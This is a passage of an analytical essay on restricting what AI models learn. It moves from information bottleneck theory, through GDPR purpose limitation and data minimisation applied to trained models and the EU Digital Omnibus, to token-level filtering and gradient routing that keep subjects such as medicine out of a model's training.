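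The claim that large models end near the limit depends on a simplified version of that limit. Calculating the true curve would require the best possible code for all of natural language, and the researchers could do this only for vocabularies of up to 50,000 tokens. They instead used the straight line I(X;Z) = I(Y;Z), on which every bit about the input yields a bit about the output. The true curve can lie below this line, as it does for the noisy coin, where a representation holds at most 0.64 bits about the label for each bit about the input. On its own, this simplification is harmless, because a model close to the line must be at least as close to the true curve.

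A more serious problem is that the line is a strict limit only if X is everything the model has read. The internal state depends on up to 512 tokens, but in the estimates X is at most four. The state can therefore hold information about the coming text that it took from words before X, which raises its measured information about the coming text without raising its measured information about X. A few estimates cross the line, which the researchers attribute to sparse data. The evidence for the rise and fall during training is therefore stronger than the evidence that the final models are nearly optimal.

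Conklin and colleagues also compared 47 open models on six benchmarks. Models with a higher ratio of output information to input information tended to score better, with a correlation of 0.52. The ratio predicted results in mathematics, reasoning and factual knowledge, including a test of graduate-level biology, physics and chemistry, but not in following instructions. This correlation is unfavorable for safety because a language model with well-compressed representations is likely to know more science than one with poorly compressed representations.

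### What is relevant to a general model?

The bottleneck removes information that does not help predict Y. For a language model, Y is the rest of the text, and knowledge of almost any subject helps predict some of it. If the training data include a manual on culturing bacteria, the objective treats an understanding of the procedure as relevant. It has no way to mark useful information as dangerous.

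In the coin example, if one user wants to know A and another wants to know B, a model that serves both has Y = (A, B). At β = 2, keeping both flips scores 2 − 2 × 2 = −2, while keeping only A scores −1. Under the same objective, a model that discarded B for a single task now retains it, and each further task adds to what the model must keep.

This problem is worse in language because the input and the target are both text. An image classifier can discard a photograph's background because the background is never the answer. A language model predicts each sentence in a document and then uses it as context for predicting the next. When Conklin and colleagues measured runs of three or four tokens, information about the preceding text and about the following text decreased together. They suspect that at this length the two are too similar for a model to compress one without the other.

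A language model can still discard much of what it reads. Fischer cites a result by Bialek and Tishby that, under certain assumptions, the amount of information the past contains about the future grows more slowly than the length of the record. Most details of a long text therefore don't help predict what comes next. But the useful part consists of regularities that recur across texts, and so does knowledge of a hazardous subject.

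A developer could choose a narrower Y. For a model that sorts customer complaints into twelve categories, the category is an obvious choice, and the method should work much as it did for clothing. The bottleneck's strongest use is with narrow targets like this one, and many systems that companies need have them. The method is harder to apply to an assistant that answers complaints in its own words, because its target is text again and a good reply may draw on almost any subject a customer raises.

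Fischer notes that when a model learns without labels, a penalty can limit how many bits a representation holds, but it is unclear how the penalty would keep the correct ones. He proposes corrupting each input in a way that destroys only irrelevant information and training the model to predict the corrupted version. Ideally, someone who already knew the future task would replace each image with a random image of the same class, so that the model could learn only the class. This moves the decision about what to discard from the objective to the data. Whoever designs the corruption must still know which differences matter and choose what to exclude.

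### Compressed inputs and knowledgeable weights

Even a perfectly chosen Y would limit only what the representation reveals about an input, and perhaps not for every attribute, since later theorems restrict what any useful representation can hide. It would not limit what the weights encode. For example, a model that predicts from a protein's sequence whether it is toxic could have a final representation of a single bit, the minimum for the task. To compute that bit, the weights must still capture a good deal about what makes proteins toxic, and someone could use the model to search for new toxins by trying one sequence after another.

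The bottleneck penalizes the bits in the representation but not the knowledge needed to compute them. Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby observe that when the input fully determines the answer, mutual information is the same for a simple rule as for one so complex that it looks random. They recommend adding noise, which makes the measure depend on how complicated the boundary between the classes is. But a complicated boundary that the task requires is still relevant information, so the objective does not push the model to remove it.

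The penalty also applies at only one point in the network, the bottleneck. A layer cannot recover information that earlier layers have lost, so the layers before the bottleneck usually hold more information about the input than the bottleneck does. Penalizing only the bottleneck is enough protection when a phone computes the bottleneck's output and sends only that to a company's server. But if the weights are public, anyone can run the encoder on an input they hold, read an earlier layer's activations, and train a new output layer on them for a different task.

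## The legal doctrine: data and models bound to a declared purpose

An information bottleneck compresses towards whatever target the developer picks, and its objective doesn't stop anyone from later using the network for another task. European data protection law addresses both the choice of purpose and later reuse, but only for personal data. An organisation must declare why it wants the data before collecting them, and must justify later uses against that declaration.

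*The European Union general data protection regulation* (Hoofnagle, van der Sloot and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2019) traces these rules to the "fair information practices" that the United States set out in the 1970s. The United States applied them seriously only to government and credit reporting. Europe extended them to most public and private organisations, first through a 1995 directive and then through the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), enforced since 2018. Under the GDPR, a controller is an organisation that decides why and how to use personal data. Personal data means any information relating to an identified or identifiable person, including names, IP addresses and browsing records.

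### What the articles require

Under the purpose limitation principle in Article 5(1)(b) of the GDPR, a controller may collect personal data only for "specified, explicit and legitimate purposes" and may not process them further in a way that is incompatible with those purposes. The purpose has to be narrow enough for someone to check later conduct against it. In *Operationalizing the Legal Principle of Data Minimization for Personalization*, Biega, Potash and colleagues (2020) note that "improving user experience" is generally too vague, and they ask whether even "personalisation" can count as a purpose. Under the checklist in PANELFIT's guidelines, *Purpose limitation*, controllers should document each purpose, state it in the privacy information people receive, review the processing regularly, and, before any new use, either check that it is compatible with the original purpose or obtain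 specific consent.

Article 5(1)(c) sets out data minimisation. Personal data must be adequate, relevant and limited to what the purpose makes necessary. Biega and colleagues explain that each word adds something:

- Adequacy can require more data. A model may perform badly for a small demographic group unless the controller collects more about its members.
- Relevance rules out data that have no bearing on the purpose. An online shop has little reason to ask for a date of birth in order to recommend products, "except where recommendations have an astrological flavor".
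- Limitation requires the controller to find the minimum. If it could get similarly good results with less personal data, the rest is probably not necessary.

*Configurable Per-Query Data Minimization for Privacy-Compliant Web APIs* (2022) cites the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), the joint body of national regulators, for the view that minimisation covers the volume of data, their types and their level of detail. An age band may therefore be lawful where an exact birthday is not. The paper also notes that the minimum depends on who receives the data, so a university research group may typically receive more than an insurer.

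Article 25 requires controllers to build these rules into their systems. By default, a system may process only the personal data necessary for each specific purpose. This limit applies to how much data the controller collects, how extensively it processes the data, how long it keeps the data and who can access it. This is the GDPR provision closest to Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of least privilege.

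Article 6(4) of the GDPR lists what a controller must consider when it wants to use data for a new purpose. The controller can skip this assessment if the person consents to the new use or if certain laws provide for it. The GDPR also presumes that scientific research with suitable safeguards is compatible with the original purpose.

### From depression research to job interviews

In *Updating Purpose Limitation for AI* (2024), Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier describe a university hospital that asks psychiatric patients for voice recordings and medical records to train a model that detects depression from speech. The hospital wants to use the model to improve diagnosis and treatment. That purpose is specific and legitimate, and the hospital can state it to the patients in a sentence.

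Minimisation then limits what the hospital may collect. The hospital needs the audio and the diagnoses, and perhaps age and sex to check that the model works equally well for different groups, but it doesn't need home addresses. If tone of voice is enough for the prediction, the hospital should probably record patients reading a standard text, because a recorded therapy session would reveal far more about them.

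Now suppose a company that sells software for screening job applicants asks for the recordings, with the patients still identifiable. The hospital would have to go through the factors in Article 6(4):

| Factor | Recordings reused to screen job applicants |
|---|---|
| Link between the old purpose and the new one | Weak, since treatment and hiring share only a technique |
| Context, including the person's relationship with the controller | Patients volunteered to a hospital that was treating them |
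| Nature of the data | Health data, which the GDPR specially protects |
| Possible consequences for the people concerned | Serious, if the company can link a patient who applies for a job to a diagnosis |
| Safeguards such as encryption or pseudonymisation | These make a leak less harmful but leave the new use unchanged |

The reuse would almost certainly fail, and the hospital would need new consent. By contrast, a second hospital that wanted the recordings for anxiety research would benefit from the presumption in favour of science.

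The result changes if the hospital trains a model itself and sells the model to the company instead. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier assume that the hospital has anonymized both the recordings and the model's weights, so that nobody can link them to a patient. The GDPR doesn't apply to anonymous data, so the hospital can sell the model without a compatibility test.

The GDPR applies again when the company runs the model on an applicant's voice, because an estimate of someone's mental health is personal data about them. But the patients' agreement doesn't bind the company here, because the applicant is a different person and the company has declared its own purpose. The company may ask the applicant for consent, which is hard to refuse when a job depends on it.

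This use would still be hard to defend. Hoofnagle and colleagues stress that the GDPR treats take-it-or-leave-it consent as suspect and that the principles in Article 5 still apply after someone consents. The employer would have to show that it needs an estimate of applicants' mental health, and for most jobs it could not. Enforcement, however, depends on someone discovering the use. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier point out, using the example of an insurer, that a company can build such a model into a larger scoring system that never stores or displays the predicted illness. An applicant who doesn't know the score exists is unlikely to complain about it.

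### Measuring necessity by performance

Judges and regulators have said little about how much data a machine-learning system needs. Computer scientists have tried to define "necessary" in a way a program can calculate, mostly by linking the purpose to a measure of the system's performance.

Biega and colleagues studied recommender systems, which predict how much a person will like a film or a place, and defined data minimisation in two ways. Under global minimisation, the controller takes the same number of ratings from everyone, using the smallest number that keeps the average loss of quality within a tolerance λ. Under per-user minimisation, each person's loss must stay within λ. Suppose λ is 0.1, and removing some ratings causes no loss for nine users but a loss of 0.5 for a tenth. The average loss is 0.05, so the removal meets the global definition, but the tenth user's loss is five times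 the per-user limit.

In their main experiment, the researchers used film ratings from about 2,500 people. The algorithm had the records of 70 per cent of these people from the start, and they restricted what it could learn about the rest. One version predicted a person's ratings from those of people with similar tastes. Its typical error was 0.915 when it had all of a person's available ratings, about 50 on average. The error was 1.062 with one random rating and 0.963 with 15. When the researchers instead chose ratings of the most-rated films, seven gave an error of 0.966, almost as low as 15 random ones.

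A system can therefore come within about 6 per cent of its original error, on average, using a small part of each record. But results differ widely between users, so the per-user standard is much harder to meet. The experiment also assumes that the controller already holds extensive data on a starting group, so it is a much better guide to collecting less from new users than to running a service that has to minimise data from its first day.

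Shanmugam, Shabanian and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Limit Data Collection via Scaling Laws*, give a rule for when to stop collecting. Performance typically improves in three phases as data accumulate. At first there is too little for the model to work reliably, then each addition brings a steady but shrinking gain, and eventually more data hardly help. They argue that a controller could not easily call further collection necessary in the last phase. Their method repeats three steps:

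1. Collect a batch of data.
2. Train the model on samples of different sizes, and fit a curve to its performance.
3. Stop if the curve's slope, the gain per additional item, has fallen below a threshold *t*. Otherwise collect another batch.

They fit a separate curve to each phase because the other curve types they tried systematically overestimated the benefit of more data. A controller that relied on those curves would collect too much data.

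Suppose a model's error after *n* items is 1/√*n*. The next item then reduces the error by about 1/(2*n*^1.5). If the threshold *t* is 0.00001 per item, collection stops at about 1,360 items, and if it is a tenth of that, at about 6,300. The stopping point can be calculated exactly once someone has chosen *t*, but the GDPR doesn't give a value for it. Shanmugam and colleagues suggest asking users what they prefer, or choosing a threshold low enough that users' experience doesn't suffer.

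They also found that users' curves vary a great deal, and that collecting more data often makes predictions worse for a particular person. Algorithms that pick the most informative data to request can concentrate collection on a few people, so collection from them may be heavy even when the total is low.

Ganesh, Shokri and colleagues (2024), in *The Data Minimization Principle in Machine Learning*, treat each entry in a dataset as a separate decision. Let B be a grid with a row for every person and a column for every attribute, where a 1 means that the controller keeps the entry. The problem is to

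minimise the number of 1s in B, subject to J(θ_B) − J(θ_full) ≤ α

θ_full stands for the weights after training on everything, and θ_B the weights after training on the remaining entries. J is the error on the original dataset, and α is the largest permitted increase. Every candidate grid requires training another model, so nobody can solve the problem exactly at a realistic size, and the researchers used approximate algorithms. On a dataset of 11,162 bank customers, a classifier lost 2 per cent accuracy when it learned from 18.75 per cent of the entries, and 5 per cent when it learned from 6.25 per cent.

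They then checked whether the smaller datasets protected the people in them. In the reconstruction test, an attacker who has stolen the reduced dataset guesses the missing values, and scores higher the closer the guesses are to the original values. In the re-identification test, the attacker has other information about a person and ranks the stolen records by how likely each is to be that person's. Ranking the right record first scores 1, ranking it fourth scores a quarter, and the risk is the average score over everyone.

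Minimisation gave less protection than the size of the cuts suggests, because attributes are correlated. A record without an income field still reveals a lot about income if it contains a job title, a postcode and a monthly mortgage payment. Ganesh and colleagues got better results when they changed the algorithms to account for privacy as well as the number of entries. Their results are persuasive evidence against using the number of deleted fields as a measure of protection.

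The formula also shows a problem with the word "necessary". If two columns contain the same information, neither is necessary on its own, because the controller can delete either one but must keep the other.

*SoK* (Staab, Jovanović and colleagues, 2025), a systematic review of the field, brings these methods into a single framework. In this framework, people provide data to a collector, such as a hospital, which passes the data to a company that trains and runs the model. A method can remove whole records, remove or blur attributes within each record, or turn records into codes that people cannot read. The review defines minimisation as any change that reduces the information available to at least one of six adversaries. Four intercept data on the way into training or use, before or after the collector processes the data. Another breaks into the collector's storage, and the last has access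 to the trained model.

This framework makes it easier to say what a method protects against. For example, removing names before a hospital sends records to a cloud company does nothing against someone who intercepted the records on their way to the hospital. Staab and colleagues find that many papers on reducing data don't mention the legal principle, and many that do leave unclear which part of it their technique meets. Controllers therefore cannot easily tell whether a standard method satisfies their legal duty.

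### When the declared purpose is the best possible model

Ganesh and colleagues interpret the purpose of collecting data for machine learning as training models "to achieve optimal performance". On that reading, any data that improve the model are necessary. If α is zero, the controller can discard only entries whose removal does not raise the error.

A purpose of this kind limits a recommender system slightly, because the gains from more data soon level off. It limits a general-purpose language model much less, because text on a new subject usually improves the model even after more text on familiar subjects has stopped helping.

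Performance-based definitions also use the full dataset as their standard. A company that has collected a lot of data can set a high benchmark with it, then argue that it needs most of the data to stay near that benchmark.

Minimisation has more effect when the declared purpose names a task and a sufficient level of performance. If the purpose is to "sort complaints into twelve categories with 95 per cent accuracy", a regulator can test whether the company has reached the target, and the company has to stop once it does. "Build the best language model we can" sets no target to test and no point at which to stop. Legislators would have to decide whether a company may declare such an open-ended purpose at all, since no algorithm can settle that.

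Biega and Finck (2021), in *Reviving Purpose Limitation and Data Minimisation in Data-Driven Systems*, argue that the two principles are not obsolete. They cite critics such as Moerel and Prins, who argued that purpose limitation "will have to be abandoned", and others who wanted companies to gather data at an unprecedented scale and reuse it freely. Biega and Finck reply that more data brings diminishing returns in search, translation, speech recognition and many other applications, so companies could often manage with much less. They see the real obstacles as a lack of precise guidance, conflicts between minimisation and fairness, the cost of removing personal data from a trained model, and weak enforcement. Their evidence supports collecting less data for each task, but it doesn't show that companies would train on fewer subjects.

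### Purpose limitation for models

Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier want to close the gap in the depression example by attaching the purpose to the model. They propose two rules, which would apply even if the data and the weights are anonymous:

- Nobody may train, use or transfer a model except for the purposes behind the collection of its training data.
- Nobody may train a model on a dataset without proving the original purpose of its collection, and both the training and the use of the model must follow that purpose.

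Under these rules, the hospital could share its model with other hospitals but not with an insurer or a recruitment company. The rules would also bind a company that built the model into a larger system, and an insurer that obtained the anonymised recordings and trained its own model. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier cite UK Biobank, a medical research collection that shared anonymised data with insurance companies, as evidence that this can happen.

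Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier mainly argue that a trained model creates a risk for people who never gave any data. A few hundred patients can volunteer their voices, and the resulting model can then estimate anyone's mental health from a recording of their voice. Individual rights over training data don't help someone telephoning an insurer, because the training data came from other people. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier regard possession of such a model as a form of power, and they want public control over it before anyone uses the model. They also argue that patients will stop volunteering if they cannot trust hospitals to keep the results within medicine.

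Existing law only partly controls the reuse of data and models for new purposes. The GDPR doesn't apply to anonymised data, and a developer can often anonymise a model's weights too, for example with differential privacy. When data remain personal, the controller that wants to reuse them judges for itself whether the new purpose is compatible with the original one, and each reuse can move a little further from that original purpose. The EU's AI Act regulates systems mainly when companies put them on the market or into use, and Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier note that it doesn't count the reuse of a model as a risk factor.

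They propose supervision in stages. Anyone who trains or reuses a model would trace where the model's data came from, then assess in advance what else people could use it for, including uses the developer doesn't intend. If the assessment finds a high-risk use such as hiring, the developer would have to register the model and its purpose in a public database. The European Commission's AI Office would check that later uses match the registered purpose.

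A developer could still publish a model's weights, and users would be bound by the stated purpose. If the model is registered, the developer would need the authority's permission before publishing the weights. The authority could instead require hosted access, in which the developer keeps the weights and lets approved users send queries. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier would leave research free and limit what happens to the resulting models. They think the proposal would make open research safer, since scientists could share models without also supplying them to insurers.

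### Objections to the proposal

The rules suit a model with one source of data and one use. A general-purpose model learns from billions of web pages written to sell bicycles, argue about films or explain tax law. A strict reading of the first rule would forbid nearly all such training. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier's summary of the second rule requires only compatible purposes, which is more workable but brings back the loose test they criticise. A developer might declare "answering users' questions" as the purpose, and almost no use would then break the rule. The proposal needs a standard for how narrow a purpose must be, and their example of "medical care" is broad.

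Reuse can also be valuable. Biega and Finck mention that developers have used recordings from voice-controlled devices to train algorithms that predict speakers' health. Unlike the depression case, this puts ordinary data to medical use, and strict purpose limitation would prevent it unless the speakers agreed. A compatibility test that considers consequences could allow this use and still forbid screening job applicants, but someone independent of the developer would have to apply it.

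The proposal would also be hard to enforce once weights are public, because a user can run them privately without the developer or the authority knowing the purpose. Hosted access avoids this problem for the riskiest models, as long as nobody steals the weights. The proposal would probably work best against insurers, employers and hospitals, which regulators can inspect and fine, and worst against people who already intend to break the law.

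### How regulators treat general-purpose models

The EDPB's Opinion 28/2024, adopted in December 2024, rejects the assumption that a model trained on personal data is always anonymous. A model counts as anonymous only if the chance of extracting personal data from its weights, or of obtaining such data through queries, is insignificant. Regulators decide this case by case. Some models that Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier would expect to escape the GDPR may therefore still be subject to it.

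The EDPB's opinion also confirms the gap they describe. If a developer trained a model unlawfully but then made it truly anonymous, the GDPR would not apply to the model's later operation, so long as that operation involves no personal data. The EDPB expressly excluded the compatibility test under Article 6(4) from the opinion.

A developer that trains on personal data without consent usually relies on "legitimate interest", a legal ground in Article 6(1)(f) of the GDPR. The EDPB expects the developer to identify a lawful interest, show that the processing is necessary for it, and weigh that interest against the rights of the people concerned. Processing is necessary only if no less intrusive method would achieve the same purpose. Necessity therefore again depends on the purpose, and developing a capable general model takes a lot of data.

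National regulators have adapted the idea of a purpose to such models. France's CNIL accepts that a developer may be unable to list every future application when training a model, and lets the developer describe the type of system and its main possible functions instead. The CNIL adds that minimisation does not rule out large training datasets, though developers should select and clean the data. The UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) treats developing a generative model and building an application on it as separate purposes, each needing its own justification. RPC's *ICO publishes updated purpose limitation guidance* (2026) reports that newer ICO guidance also covers the compatible purposes that a 2025 British statute added, and advises businesses to specify their purposes more tightly.

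The French approach is practical, but it places few demands on developers of general-purpose models. They may declare the purpose as "a large language model that can write, translate, summarise and program", which excludes hardly any subject.

The AI Act uses a related concept, "intended purpose", which is the use the provider intends for a system. Most of the Act's duties depend on it, because a system is high-risk if its intended purpose falls in a listed area such as recruitment. Bertuzzi (2025) observes in *How AI's 'intended purpose' could define companies' EU regulatory burden* that the concept comes from product safety law and fits general-purpose systems badly. Some providers already try to reduce their duties by excluding high-risk uses in their terms of service, which doesn't change what the model can do.

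The Act does regulate some changes of use. A company that turns a general-purpose system into a tool for screening applicants takes on the duties of a provider of a high-risk system. But the company doesn't have to show that the new use fits the purpose for which others collected the training data.

General-purpose models also have their own rules. Their providers must prepare technical documentation, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. For the most powerful models, providers must also evaluate and reduce "systemic risks", which include making it easier to develop weapons. These rules come closer to AI safety than anything in the GDPR. They let the provider choose how to reduce the risk, so either a refusal system or a model that never learned the dangerous material could satisfy them.

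### The Digital Omnibus

The European Commission proposed changes to the GDPR on 19 November 2025, in a package called the Digital Omnibus. According to Mondaq's *EU Digital Omnibus proposals to reform data and AI laws*, the clause on AI would let companies rely on legitimate interest to train models on personal data, and people could opt out. A compromise text of May 2026 deleted the clause, according to Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026). The Council of the EU, which represents the member states, included the clause again, as Article 88bis, in the position it agreed on 21 October 2026.

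The proposal is not yet law. *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026) reports that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the Council's text and that the European Parliament is expected to settle its own position in February 2027. Negotiations between the institutions can begin only after that. In early October, *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* (Ströbele Romero, 2026) described the camps in Parliament as still far apart. A separate part of the package, which postponed deadlines in the AI Act, has been in force since July 2026.

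The Council declined to narrow the definition of personal data, as White explains in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* (2026). The dispute is now mostly about Article 88bis. KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026) points out that many companies already train on the basis of legitimate interest, so the article would do more to settle a legal controversy than to change what they do. In *AI*, the campaign group noyb, founded by Max Schrems, objects strongly. It argues that the text presumes companies' interests outweigh people's rights, covers data that people entered decades ago, and offers no safeguards beyond duties that already exist.

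The reform would leave Article 5 in place. According to Loyens & Loeff's *The Digital Omnibus*, the Commission's original version would still require necessity assessments and data minimisation. Companies would therefore have to show that they need the personal data they train on. But if the law accepts AI development itself as a legitimate interest, and a company defines success as the best performance, that requirement will exclude little data.

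### From limits on data to limits on capability

Data protection law regulates personal data, not dangerous knowledge as such. A laboratory protocol for culturing a pathogen contains no personal data once someone has removed the authors' names, so purpose limitation and minimisation do not apply when a developer trains a model on it. The GDPR would regulate a hospital's use of patients' voices far more strictly than a company's use of ten thousand virology papers.

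Even for personal data, minimisation is designed to preserve what the model can do. Each of the formulas above removes data on condition that performance stays almost the same. The bank classifier that learned from less than a fifth of the entries was nearly as good at its task as the original, so it had learned most of the same pattern. A developer who wants a model to be bad at virology instead needs performance to fall on that subject and stay up on others. Staab and colleagues' six adversaries reflect the same priority as the formulas, since all of them try to learn about the people behind the data and none tries to get the model to perform a harmful task.

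Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier's proposal covers models, but it restricts how people may use a model's abilities without removing those abilities from the weights. Hosted access makes the restriction more secure because users don't get the weights. Without hosted access, the restriction is like telling an airline clerk not to print the passenger list but leaving the file unlocked.

The doctrine's procedure transfers to AI training better than its substance does. A company building a customer-service model could declare in advance which tasks the model is for and how well it must perform them. It would then have to justify the subjects in its training data. To decide whether to include virology papers, it could train small models with and without them and compare how well the models answer customers. If the difference is below a threshold, the papers are unnecessary and the company leaves them out.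 This applies Shanmugam and colleagues' stopping rule to subjects instead of quantities of data. It works only if the company has promised adequate performance on named tasks rather than the best performance on everything.

The compatibility test could apply when the company wants to sell the same model to laboratories. Most of the factors in Article 6(4) apply with small changes: how the new use relates to the old one, who the new users are, what kind of knowledge they need, what harm could follow and what safeguards exist. The company might then train a second version that includes the virology papers and offer it only to approved laboratories, while its other customers keep using the first.

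## Keeping chosen knowledge out during training

If a company applied data minimisation to the subjects a model learns, it would have to justify including each one. A customer-service model would learn no virology, chess or medieval poetry, because customers never ask about them. Many safety researchers prefer the opposite rule, under which the developer trains the model on everything except a few named subjects and must justify each exclusion. The model would still learn chess and medieval poetry, but not virology, which can help someone make a weapon.

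Excluding only listed hazards suits general-purpose models, whose developers cannot predict every task that users will bring. But it misses any hazard that nobody has thought of. One of Saltzer and Schroeder's eight principles sets the opposite default for computer systems, which should refuse access unless someone has granted it. A mistake under that default usually shuts out a legitimate user, who complains, whereas a mistake in a list of exclusions leaves dangerous knowledge in the model, where it will probably go unnoticed.

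Researchers call the excluded subject the forget domain, even if the model never learned it. The retain domain is everything the model must still learn. A method works to the extent that it lowers performance on the forget domain while preserving it on the retain domain.

### One sentence, three methods

Suppose the forget domain is medicine and the training data include this sentence:

> The farmer had pneumonia and needed intravenous antibiotics, so his neighbours brought in the harvest.

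**Document filtering** makes one decision about the whole text that contains the sentence:

1. A classifier, which is a small model trained on labelled examples, scores each document for how medical it is.
2. The developer chooses a threshold and deletes every document that scores above it.
3. The main model trains normally on the rest.

A filter that keeps or removes whole documents will keep a village history that barely mentions illness, and the model will learn a little medicine from it. The same filter will remove an entire article on lung disease among farm workers, including what it says about the harvest. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) found that both mistakes are common in a large collection of educational web pages. Only about 23 per cent of the documents contained no medical tokens. Their document classifier marked 18 per cent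 of the documents as medical, but only half the tokens in those documents were medical.

**Token filtering** makes a separate decision about each token. The classifier looks at the words on both sides, since "virus" may belong to medicine or to computer security, and here it marks "pneumonia and needed intravenous antibiotics". The developer can then do one of two things:

- *Mask the loss.* The model processes the full sentence and predicts each token, but the training code ignores its errors on the marked ones. No weight changes to make "pneumonia" more likely after "The farmer had". The model still has "pneumonia" in view when it predicts "so his neighbours", however, so it may learn that people with pneumonia need help with the harvest.
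- *Replace the token.* The code also swaps each marked token for a placeholder that means "hidden". The model gets "The farmer had", a row of blanks, and "so his neighbours brought in the harvest". It learns no medicine from the sentence, but it has to predict the ending from a text with a hole in it.

**Gradient routing** keeps all the text and controls where in the network the model stores what it learns:

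1. Before training, the developer reserves a small part of the network for medicine.
2. The model processes the full sentence and predicts every token.
3. For the marked tokens, the code calculates the usual changes to the weights, then blocks those outside the reserved part.
4. For the other tokens, training proceeds as normal.
5. After training, the developer deletes the reserved part by setting its weights to zero.

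Deleting those weights should remove whatever the model learned by predicting "antibiotics". Some versions of the method route single tokens, while others route documents or whole batches of text.

### Training models without medicine

Rathi and Radford made the most detailed comparison of document and token filtering. Their models were too small to show dangerous abilities, so they used medicine as a harmless stand-in. The models were meant to keep their knowledge of biology, which made the test harder because biology overlaps with medicine. They counted clinical knowledge, virology, immunology and medical genetics as medicine, but not public health, psychiatry or non-medical biochemistry.

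They first needed labels for individual tokens, which people rarely produce by hand. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal state into thousands of features, many of which correspond to a recognisable topic. They picked out about 600 medical features in Google's Gemma 2 9B and labelled a token as medical if it strongly activated at least two of them. They also labelled neighbouring tokens that activated the features more weakly, so that the label covers all of "insert the catheter", not only "catheter". Running this on the full training data would have taken far too much compute, so they used the labels to train a much smaller classifier.

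With it they trained models of 61 million to 1.8 billion weights. In one test, using models with 521 million weights, they varied the share of the data they filtered from 3 to 50 per cent. For the same loss of medical knowledge, filtering tokens reduced the models' knowledge of biology less than filtering whole documents did.

Their headline measure is the compute slowdown, which expresses lost knowledge as wasted computing power:

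1. Train a model on filtered data with an amount of computing power C, and measure its loss on medical text.
2. Use a series of ordinary models to estimate how much computing power, C₀, an unfiltered model needs to reach the same loss.
3. The slowdown is C divided by C₀.

At 1.8 billion weights, the slowdown was more than 7,000-fold for token replacement and about 30-fold for document filtering. In this series, training compute grows roughly with the square of a model's size, because larger models also train on more text. On that basis, the largest model predicted medical text about as well as an ordinary model of 330 million weights after document filtering, and about as well as one of 22 million after token replacement. The smallest model reported in the comparison had 61 million weights, so the 7,000 figure probably depends on extrapolating the curve below that size and is best treated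 as an order-of-magnitude estimate.

The slowdown does not measure how long someone would need to teach the finished model medicine, which is usually far less work than training a model from scratch. It also measures how well a model predicts text, not how well it uses knowledge. Rathi and Radford therefore tested their largest models on medical questions from Indian entrance exams and the United States licensing exam. All the filtered models scored close to chance. Their scores in other sciences and the humanities did not drop noticeably, though token filtering slightly lowered biology scores.

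They also asked the models questions that the public types into search engines. A stronger model judged the token-filtered models' answers to be ten to twenty times less correct than the unfiltered model's. When asked how adults get botulism, the model trained with masked loss listed bullying, peer pressure and social media as causes, while the document-filtered model did mention contaminated food.

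Filtering documents and filtering tokens both became more effective as the models grew, with the gap between filtered and unfiltered models widening at every increase in scale. This matters because developers of large models would have little use for a safeguard that works only on small ones.

### Refusing questions about an unknown subject

One concern about filtering is that a model may need to know a subject to recognise and decline dangerous questions about it. Earlier work supports this, since models that have seen less offensive language are worse at identifying it. Rathi and Radford tested the concern by training each model to refuse health questions and answer ordinary requests, then trying new examples of both.

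The model trained with replaced tokens refused health questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, but did not refuse ordinary requests notably more often. The model trained with loss masking gave slightly fewer correct refusals than the unfiltered model, and the document-filtered model refused ordinary requests almost as often as health questions.

Rathi and Radford suggest that the model only has to tell familiar tokens from unfamiliar ones, which is easier than judging whether a familiar word is offensive in context. In a further test that fits this explanation, models trained with token filtering could separate medicine from other subjects but were poor at separating neurology from infectious disease. A developer could therefore train such a model to refuse a whole forget domain, but would struggle to make it refuse one part and discuss another.

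### When the classifier makes mistakes

Even Rathi and Radford's best classifier disagreed with their reference labels on 11 per cent of tokens. When they flipped more labels at random, a small rise in the error rate made filtering much less effective. A developer can compensate by lowering the classifier's threshold so that it removes anything that looks remotely medical. Large models can still learn most of the retain domain from what is left, but their performance falls somewhat in all areas.

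Filtering also has to start early. When the researchers started it 40 per cent of the way through training, it was about ten times less effective.

Filters can also remove useful text by mistake. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) describes a classifier for hazardous biology that caught 98 per cent of its targets, but only 44 per cent of what it flagged was hazardous. Using it meant discarding more than 8 per cent of the training data.

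Gradient routing is partly a response to the problem of examples that labelling misses. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues introduced the method in *Gradient Routing* (2024) and found that it often catches unlabelled text. In one experiment, they trained a language model of 303 million weights and routed a single token, "California", to one number in the model's internal state. After training, that number was also associated with Oregon, Texas, Sacramento and other places that they had not routed.

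This is called absorption. Suppose the classifier misses the sentence about the farmer. The reserved part of the network has already learned to predict medical words from labelled text, so it helps to predict "antibiotics" here. The remaining error is then small, so training does little to teach the rest of the network the same thing. With filtering, a missed sentence trains the whole network as any other sentence would.

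Cloud and colleagues tested this on children's stories, using a model with 28 million weights. The forget domain was all stories that mentioned forests, trees or woodlands, about a fifth of the total. When they labelled every such story, filtering was the most robust method, as they expected. When they left some unlabelled, gradient routing removed more knowledge than filtering did. Gradient routing also made the model worse at other stories, and the damage grew with the amount of text they routed.

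They then tried virology in a model of 0.7 billion weights, routing only 20 tokens, such as "virus", "genome" and "vaccine". Deleting the reserved part at first raised the loss by 1.94 on ordinary text and 1.69 on virology. After a short repair on ordinary text and a little retraining on virology, the loss was 0.03 higher on ordinary text and 0.18 higher on virology. This is decent evidence that a few labels can isolate a wider subject, although the deletion also damaged performance on ordinary text.

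### Selective Gradient Masking

Shilov and colleagues refined the method in December 2025 and named their version Selective Gradient Masking. It sorts text into three groups and treats each differently:

| Text | While the model predicts | When the weights change |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled as forget domain | The whole network runs | Only the reserved weights change |
| Labelled as retain domain | The reserved part is off | Only the other weights change |
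| Unlabelled | The whole network runs | All weights change |

The training described in the second row teaches the model to work without the part it will later lose. The restriction in the first row is stricter than the original method's. The original method blocked the error signal at certain points inside the network, which distorted the changes to other weights and still let some of the forget domain through. Selective Gradient Masking calculates every change normally, then discards those outside the reserved part. In each layer, the reserved part was one of 32 attention heads, which carry information between tokens, and 64 of a few thousand other units.

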